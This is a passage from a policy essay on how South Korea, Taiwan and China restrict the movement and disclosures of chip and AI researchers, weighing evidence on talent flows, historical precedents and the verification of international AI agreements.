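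In 2026 parliament also extended the Criminal Act's espionage offence, which had covered only help for an "enemy state" (in practice, North Korea), to cover help for other foreign states. The National Intelligence Service has announced that it will treat unauthorised disclosures of sensitive information as serious espionage, according to the law firm Yoon & Yang. Engineers now have to consider the espionage law when they email files to foreign colleagues. The firm advises companies to classify their information and review how they share it across borders.

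Judges have begun to impose long sentences. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory-chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese competitor. That December prosecutors charged ten more people over leaks to the same company. One had allegedly copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand, so a laptop search at an airport would not have found them.

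Employers can act before a leak by asking a court to enforce an agreement not to work for a competitor. The judge weighs what the employer needs to protect, the employee's position, the length of the ban and whether the employee got anything in return. In early 2024, SK hynix, a leading maker of the memory used in AI chips, won a court order barring a former researcher from working at its American competitor Micron, where he had become an executive. The court set a penalty of 10 million won for each day he disobeyed. His two-year agreement had less than five months left by then.

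South Korea has only two big memory-chip makers, so a specialist who leaves one and is banned from joining the other or a foreign competitor may have to give up the field for two years. Taiwan limits noncompete agreements to two years as well and requires the employer to pay compensation.

The secrecy rules have also affected people who were not trying to sell technology. In 2020, groups supporting sick chip workers filed a constitutional complaint, arguing that rules against disclosing core technology could keep workers from learning which chemicals they had handled.

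### Did fewer secrets leave?

South Korean police recorded 27 cases of technology leaking abroad in 2024, the most on record, and eight in the first half of 2025, according to Financial News' *National Police Agency, 100-Day Intensive Crackdown* (2025). They recorded nine in 2021. These numbers aren't evidence of whether the laws work, because police find more cases when they look harder, and they began a hundred-day crackdown two days after the new penalties took effect. Taiwan's count of a hundred-odd poaching investigations has the same problem.

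Neither country seems to have published an estimate of how many engineers stayed home or kept quiet because of the rules. An estimate for Taiwan's permit would be particularly hard to make, because the permit covers few people and started less than a year after the espionage offence.

Travel restrictions with time limits can expire before an engineer joins a Chinese company, as Liang Mong-song's career shows. Liang left a senior research post at TSMC in 2009 and later worked for Samsung. TSMC sued, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. In 2017 he became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and he is widely credited with its progress to much more advanced chips. A three-year travel restriction would have expired years earlier, even if state funding for his work had made him subject to one.

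A permanent restriction might have kept him out of China, but it would also have applied to every colleague who only wanted to visit family.

### Next to Order No. 841

| | Taiwan's permit | South Korean bans on joining competitors | Order No. 841, technology ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Mainland China | None; the ban concerns an employer | Every country |
| Who is covered | People who know the secrets of listed, mainly state-funded projects | People who signed an agreement | Citizens whose breach of technology rules may endanger security |
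| Published criteria | Technology list, funding test and accepted reasons | Factors from earlier judgments | Named types of rule, plus "other regulations" |
| Time limit | Three years after the work or funding ends | Set by the agreement and the court | None stated |
| Court review | After an appeal to the cabinet | A court imposes the ban | Possible on paper |

Order No. 841 is milder than Taiwan's permit in one respect, because it applies only after a breach of the rules. Taiwan restricts people because of what they know, even if they have done nothing wrong. Its permit resembles China's unpublished approval list for AI staff in this respect, except that a Taiwanese researcher is notified, knows when the restriction will end, and can travel to most of the world without asking permission.

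Some engineers could face both Taiwan's permit rules and China's exit bans. IANS's *Taiwanese visiting China could face arrest for involvement in sensitive technology* (2026) reports, citing an anonymous security source, that the order's exit bans could apply to Taiwanese because Beijing counts them as Chinese nationals. Focus Taiwan's *China's new entry-exit rules could raise risks for Taiwanese* (2026) reports that the Mainland Affairs Council also sees a greater danger for Taiwanese travellers. The day before the order took effect, the council named chip and high-tech staff among five groups at risk, according to Focus Taiwan's Japanese edition. An engineer could get Taipei's permission to attend a conference in Shanghai and then be unable to come home, which gives Taiwan a reason to require permits besides preventing leaks.

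### Could another democracy copy the permit?

Taiwan's constitution protects freedom of movement and allows limits only by law and only where necessary, for instance to avert an emergency or protect the public interest, according to staff training slides from National Taipei University of Technology. The permit requirement probably meets the first condition because the legislature passed it. It is more doubtful that every part of it is necessary, since a researcher who wants to sell a secret can do so in Bangkok, and it is hard to see what a ban on visiting a cousin in China adds.

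Tying the permit to public money helps to justify it, since researchers can treat it as a condition of the grant, much as American officials accept travel rules with a security clearance. But when the government adds a technology to its list, agencies must also review projects whose funding ended within the previous three years. A scientist could finish a project, move to another job and then learn that she needs permission to go to China. A fairer rule would apply only to people who knew about it when they joined the project.

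The military threat to Taiwan makes its travel permit easier to justify. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force, so a court would probably accept that helping China's chip or weapons industry endangers Taiwan. Staff at Taiwan's main weapons research institute need approval for any trip abroad, according to the defence ministry's draft rules. The Cross-Strait Act lets the cabinet restrict everyone's travel to mainland China for a limited time after a grave incident, if the legislature agrees or fails to vote within a month. The Dutch and Canadian governments face no comparable threat and would find it much harder to justify stopping engineers from taking holidays in China.

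South Korea is technically still at war with North Korea and loses technology mainly to China, yet it relies on punishing leaks and enforcing contracts rather than on travel permits. Other democracies could copy its approach more easily than Taiwan's because most already have laws on trade secrets.

A government that has a permit system may want to extend it. In December 2025 Taiwan's cabinet approved a bill that would require legislators to get permission from a panel of government agencies before going to China, Taipei Times reported. Many legislators know defence secrets, so the security argument for the bill is reasonable. But opposition politicians often visit China, and the bill would let the government they oppose decide whether they could go. The bill still needed approval from the legislature, where the opposition held the majority.

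## Do closed states enforce better? The arguments and the evidence on talent

The idea that authoritarian states have an enforcement advantage combines five separate claims:

1. Officials can restrict a person without a court being able to stop them.
2. They can act fast and in secret.
3. They can reach inside private firms.
4. The restrictions stop knowledge from spreading.
5. Democracies can't copy the restrictions and remain democracies.

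Few writers defend all five claims. Donald Clarke's reply to Huawei's lawyers supports the claim about courts. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* supports the claim about secrecy, reporting that officials have given no guidance on which roles or expertise the travel controls cover. Alexander Yen comes closest to making the whole argument in an article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs. He calls it "unthinkable" that Western governments would go as far as China has, and warns that liberal societies may protect their best researchers' freedom to leave while rivals keep theirs at home.

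The claim about courts is the strongest, because an engineer refused without a written decision has little to challenge in court. Speed and secrecy are less unique to China, as the US Commerce Secretary's private letter to Anthropic shows. Chinese officials can get a company to hold its engineers' passports, but the user data sent to Claude suggests that they don't see everything firms do.

Taiwan's travel permit weakens the claim about democracies, at least for a small group of people and one destination. The claim about stopping the spread of knowledge matters most, because a government could do everything else on the list and still lose the technology.

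### Bostrom's case for surveillance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that some dangers would require far more control over individuals than any democracy now has. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

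Bostrom imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard discovers how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, Szilard would have to tell them why, which would spread the idea. If the government banned nuclear physics, students and professors shut out of their field would try to guess the reason, and some would succeed. Scientists abroad would also make the discovery on their own. Bostrom concludes that censorship is "at best a stopgap measure".

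This part of the paper counts against controls on travel and publication, which also try to stop information from spreading. Bostrom's own solution is to watch what people do. He describes a device that everyone wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones, and software that analyses the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of global output. He argues that if a single person could cause a pandemic that killed billions, a state that refused such safeguards for the sake of its citizens' privacy would be a "delinquent" member of the international community.

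Bostrom doesn't recommend building this system now. He leaves open whether the urn holds a black ball and admits that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an online essay about the paper, complains that readers often miss these conditions. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

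*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, another online essay, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom replies that even one person in a million could be too many if each could destroy a city.

Even if Bostrom is right about bombs and viruses, his argument fits AI research poorly. He defends the power to suppress acts that almost everyone condemns, but China's government, like most others, wants more AI research. A government that can stop its scientists won't do so unless it wants to. Bostrom also notes that perfect control inside their own borders doesn't solve the problem when states race each other towards a dangerous technology.

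### Where Chinese-trained researchers work

The share of researchers who stay in China rose before the exit controls began, which suggests that the controls are not the main thing keeping them there.

The best figures come from NeurIPS, one of the leading conferences on machine learning. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang looked at more than 10,000 authors of papers accepted for the 2025 conference, about 40 per cent of the total, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026). They treated the country of a person's first degree as the country of origin. The 2019 figures below come from an earlier edition of the same project, as reported by Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

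| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Share of Chinese-educated authors working in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The earlier samples were much smaller (675 people in 2019), and Sheehan and Zhuang give slightly different figures for 2022, with 42 per cent working in the United States and 28 per cent in China. The trend is large enough to hold despite these differences. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that The Economist's separate count of the 2025 conference found that nearly 70 per cent of authors with a first degree from China had remained there.

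Ma and Yang give two likely reasons. China's booming AI industry has more jobs for graduates, and tighter US visa rules make it harder for Chinese graduate students to reach America. *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (The News International, 2026) reports that Ma called the Chinese industry "formidable" and pointed to companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. DeepSeek was reportedly holding passports by then, but one small company can't explain a shift among thousands of people. Up to that point, American visa policy may have kept more Chinese researchers at home than Chinese exit policy had.

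Some countries keep a larger share of their researchers than China does, without making them ask permission to travel. According to the Carnegie Endowment, 89 per cent of authors who took their first degree in the United States work there, and South Korea keeps 77 per cent. Europe keeps 60 per cent, a smaller share than China, so freedom to leave does not guarantee that people will stay.

China still loses more of these researchers than it gains. Its net loss in the 2025 sample was 1,729 people, while the United States had a net gain of 2,145. For every American-educated author working in China, there were 30 Chinese-educated authors working in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. This ratio compares where people took their first degree with where they work now, so it doesn't count Chinese researchers who went to America for a doctorate and then returned, although IANS's *China struggles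 to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) presents it as a count of moves in each direction.

### People who went to America

Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on 100 Chinese-educated researchers who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were working in China and three were elsewhere. These researchers had lived through the pandemic travel bans, the prosecutions of Chinese-born professors and repeated threats to student visas. The sample is small, but it is evidence against the idea that Chinese AI researchers are leaving America in large numbers.

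Outside AI, more scientists have been returning to China. The number returning across all fields rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, and more than half of the nearly 10,000 who returned over the period came from the United States, according to *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (Stanford Center on China’s Economy and Institutions, 2026). *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (Times Higher Education, 2026) attributes the continuing departures partly to a more hostile American foreign policy and larger Chinese research budgets. American AI companies may be keeping their researchers because they pay far more than university laboratories can.

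The few AI researchers who return to China can matter a great deal. One of Sheehan and Zhuang's ten, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Many American start-ups now build on Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot's Kimi, which are free to download, so they benefit from some of the expertise Yang took to China.

DeepSeek's papers show how much a Chinese company can achieve with researchers who never left China. In a June 2026 study for the Hoover Institution, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart identified 356 researchers credited on the company's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose careers they could trace, 145 (53.5 per cent) had worked and studied only at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent ended up in China. The 80 with some American experience were the most cited group, and most of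 them are now in China.

The 70 per cent figure is compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's finding that only 10 per cent had gone to China. Johnston and Zegart started with people who wrote DeepSeek's papers, most of whom were bound to be in China. Their sample could not include people who studied in America and stayed there to work for Google. The study is good evidence of where DeepSeek finds its staff, but not of how many Chinese researchers return from the United States.

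The original study found that 31 people had worked on all five DeepSeek papers it examined, and the updated study found 31 who had worked on all seven. Apparently nobody in this core team stopped contributing between early 2025 and April 2026, the first year in which DeepSeek reportedly held passports. That would be consistent with passport custody helping to keep staff. But they may have stayed because DeepSeek was one of the most admired AI companies in the world that year, and the count may miss departures because some companies list authors who have since left.

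None of these figures covers the period after the 2026 controls. DeepSeek's latest paper in the study appeared in April, a month before Bloomberg reported the approval list. The next NeurIPS opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS 2026). Authors normally submit in May, so those papers will also mostly reflect decisions made before the controls. Counting how many authors from companies such as Alibaba present in person would be a quicker test, though organisers would have to separate travel restrictions from visa problems.

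### What science lost after 1914

Even when controls don't end anyone's career, they can also keep knowledge from spreading by cutting researchers off from colleagues abroad. The First World War did this to scientists on both sides. Journals stopped crossing the front lines, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted those from Germany and its allies, keeping them out of international conferences until the mid-1920s.

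*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) found that after 1914 scientists cited recent foreign work less, and the titles of papers from the two sides in the war became less alike. It also compared scientists in fields that had relied on the best foreign research with those in fields that had relied on research from home. American biochemists had depended heavily on work from abroad, while American biologists had mostly used American work. The biochemists' productivity fell by 33 per cent relative to the biologists', according to a summary published by the LSE.

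The affected scientists also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and fewer new ideas that later appeared in patents. Iaria and colleagues found that the loss was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of research as for those who had relied on the top 3 per cent, and that the most productive scientists lost the most in absolute terms.

The study supports the claim that breaking contact keeps knowledge from spreading. But the break also hurt the Americans, who ended up on the winning side. An engineer in Hangzhou who can't go to a conference can neither leak nor learn anything there. Chinese officials are reportedly putting the most important researchers on the approval list, and in 1914 such researchers had the most to lose from isolation.

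The comparison with AI is limited because a biochemist in 1916 might not have been able to get a German journal at all, while anyone in Hangzhou can read most American papers on the day they appear. Today's controls mainly cut off practical knowledge passed on in conversation, such as why a method failed at scale. In an article for the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), a scholar named Li predicted that famous researchers would still find ways to move but that students and mid-career engineers would move less. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said, referring to this kind of practical knowledge. If Li is right, the delay might be a few years, as it was for inventors affected by American secrecy orders in the Second World War.

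### Fear and bad news

Critics of the supposed authoritarian advantage often say that frightened people don't tell rulers the truth. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma, in which a ruler knows less about what people really think as their fear grows. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported enormous harvests that didn't exist. The state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. Amartya Sen has argued that a free press and elections prevent such famines because they keep governments from ignoring a disaster.

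Chinese leaders know about this problem. State journalists write confidential reports for senior officials about matters they can't publish, and Beijing sends teams to inspect provinces and companies. These channels can uncover a corrupt mayor but are less likely to uncover a mistake in the approval list, because officials depend on companies to tell them which engineers matter. Companies have reason to exaggerate their engineers' importance when they want subsidies and to play it down when they want the engineers to travel.

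Officials need very little information to hold someone's passport. A ministry can keep the wrong engineers at home and still count the policy as a success because they all stayed. Fear of reporting bad news does much more harm when officials are looking for dangerous work, because the people who know about that work are the ones who would get into trouble. China's 2020 directive on COVID-19 papers made such reporting riskier.

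### Leaving before the controls arrive

People who expect restrictions may go abroad early. In the Carnegie sample, 31 per cent of Chinese-educated authors, or roughly 1,800 people, already worked outside China. Chinese officials cannot hold their passports unless they visit. People are also added to the approval list only after they have become important, so a talented student can leave before she is on it.

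The figures so far suggest the opposite, since a growing share of Chinese-educated researchers stay. The reply also conflates the aim of keeping talent with that of keeping today's training methods from rivals. A student who leaves at 22 takes her future work with her but no company secrets. Her departure is a loss if Beijing wants to keep talent, but if it mainly wants to protect those methods, it can let her go and concentrate on engineers who have worked on a frontier model.

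The controls may do more harm by discouraging people from coming back. A Chinese researcher in California who considers a job at DeepSeek now has to ask whether she, her husband and her children will be able to leave again. Yen reminds ambitious scientists that Yao Tongbin and Deng Jiaxian, who returned from the West to work on China's weapons programmes, were persecuted in the Cultural Revolution. DeepSeek's most cited authors are those with American experience, so losing future returnees could hurt China more than the departures it prevents would have. Nobody has yet published figures that could show whether this is happening.

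### Courts, reporters and whistleblowers

In open societies, some people's job is to find official mistakes, and others can do so without losing their freedom. Court defeats and press coverage helped discredit the China Initiative, but only after many careers had suffered. Some people in closed states expose official mistakes too. In 2003 Jiang Yanyong, a retired military doctor in Beijing, told journalists that officials were hiding SARS cases. Foreign media published the story, and within weeks the government had dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing. The authorities later detained Jiang for writing about the 1989 Tiananmen killings.

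But correction takes time, as Feng Tao's case showed. A court that can restore a professor's reputation still can't recall a dangerous method once people have copied it. The same openness also makes secrets harder to keep, as the US government learned with the hydrogen bomb article.

This is a disadvantage for a democracy that wants to keep a method secret, but it helps a government find out whether a laboratory is doing something it has banned, because a frightened employee has someone to report it to. Bostrom, who is more willing than most to consider surveillance, also recommends better systems for whistleblowers.

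### Promises that outsiders can't check

A closed state may be able to stop an activity at home but still fail to convince other countries that it has. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) explains part of the difficulty. An inspection thorough enough to prove that a country is keeping a promise may also show its rivals where to attack. If that danger outweighs the benefit of an agreement, the countries won't make one.

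The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built the largest secret germ weapons programme in history. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, officials blamed tainted meat. The Soviet government had great power over its biologists and used it to hide the violation. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992.

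In 2002, Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons but could not persuade Washington of this. The UN Security Council gave inspectors the power to interview Iraqi scientists outside the country, with their families, because few people expected them to speak freely in Baghdad. Inspectors had made little use of this power when the war began in March 2003.

Closed states have sometimes let inspectors in. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the Soviet Union allowed American inspectors to live beside a missile factory for years. Inspectors can count missiles, and could in principle count AI chips, but an idea for training a model more efficiently leaves much less for them to find. To prove that it wasn't working on such an idea, a company might have to show its code to foreigners. China's controls are meant to prevent that, and American laboratories wouldn't like it either.

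### Could China use these controls to stop research?

China's controls keep technology from rivals while the work continues at home. A government that wanted to stop the work could use some of the same tools. Officials already have a list of important researchers and a say in many companies' funding and stock market listings, and employers are used to acting on their informal requests. Senior leaders could probably make Alibaba cancel a large training run within days, much as they halted Ant Group's listing.

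Small experiments would be much harder to stop, because many useful ones need only a few chips. A travel approval system records only where people go, so it would not reveal what they do in the laboratory. Companies also lose little by holding employees' passports, but a ban on their research would destroy the business that local governments want to protect.

A case from biology gives some idea of what to expect. In November 2018 MIT Technology Review reported that He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, was trying to create gene-edited babies. He then announced that twins had already been born. Chinese guidelines had forbidden using edited embryos in pregnancies since 2003 but carried no criminal penalty. A court sentenced He to three years in prison, and China later made the practice a crime. The state punished him severely, but only after a foreign magazine had found the evidence, some of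 it in a public register of clinical trials.

A government that wanted to stop AI research would need to find the projects before they succeeded, and to accept falling behind if other countries carried on.

### Proposals to monitor researchers

The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence addresses this problem by proposing a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban certain research, including work that makes it harder to verify compliance, such as a faster training method that lets someone build a dangerous model with fewer chips than inspectors look for.

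Verification would have to involve people as well as hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check large-scale AI work. Three use chip features or devices attached to the chips, and three rely on staff, for example through whistleblower programmes.

Verification that relies on staff, including the interviews on Scher's list, works only if researchers can speak honestly. An inspector would learn little from an engineer whose employer holds her passport and whose children need permission to travel, because she would have good reason to deny any forbidden work even if it was going on. China could offer to let named researchers go abroad with their families for interviews, as the Security Council required of Iraq, but it would have to suspend its exit controls for the people it most wants to restrict. The controls that help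 Beijing keep its methods secret would therefore make it a less credible treaty partner.

American researchers could speak more freely to inspectors than Chinese researchers could, although trade secrets law would limit what they could reveal. But a democracy would have other difficulties. Official review of every AI paper would be a prior restraint, and following researchers around because of their skills would be hard to justify in any court that applies a proportionality test.

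Governments could start with narrower measures. Bostrom suggests monitoring scientists in certain biological laboratories and checking the backgrounds of people who work there. The United States already requires FBI checks on people who handle the most dangerous pathogens. A similar rule for AI would cover the few hundred or few thousand people with access to the largest training runs, who chose their jobs and could leave them. It would miss small teams, so it would work best alongside controls on chips.

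For broader monitoring, Bostrom proposes designs in which several independent bodies must agree before anyone can see the data, and officials see only what they need. He doesn't know how likely this is to work. These safeguards are more likely to fail in a country where one party controls all the supposedly independent bodies.

### Keeping people with money and purpose

Several writers think democracies should compete for researchers instead of restraining them. Yen's plan relies on a sense of civic purpose as well as money for research. Sheehan and Zhuang call for better teaching in American high schools, more research grants and more predictable visas. In *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI’s Talent Base*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) also recommend investing in science education and in attracting talent from abroad. Ma has proposed repealing the 2020 order that restricts visas for Chinese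 graduate students, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of his Washington Post article.

There is a strong case that money and good jobs attract and keep researchers. The United States kept 87 of those 100 Chinese researchers without any power to stop them from leaving, and China raised its own retention rate mostly by building companies where people wanted to work. Yen describes Song-Chun Zhu, who left Los Angeles for Beijing in 2020. His ideas were unfashionable in America and his background made people suspicious, and China gave him a lavishly funded institute.

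There is less evidence that civic purpose influences researchers' choices. The 2021 survey that Yen cites found that top researchers choose where to live according to professional opportunities, lifestyle, political climate and personal relationships. Political climate is the closest of these to civic purpose, but a researcher can like living in a free country without feeling any duty to work for it. Yen's proposal that people who leave repay the public for their training would have little effect on engineers whose new employers could pay the bill.

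The United States may be giving up some of this advantage. IANS notes that recent visa restrictions and cuts to research funding may not show in the data yet, because most people in the sample chose where to study years ago. In a September 2026 report on American science talent, Johnston and Zegart warned that the country's lead over China was narrowing rapidly.

Good pay also does little to protect a particular secret. A well-paid engineer may still tell a friend how a model works, and Charles Lieber took Chinese money while holding one of the best posts at Harvard. If a government worried about dangerous AI research paid for more researchers, it would get more of that research unless it also decided what they worked on.
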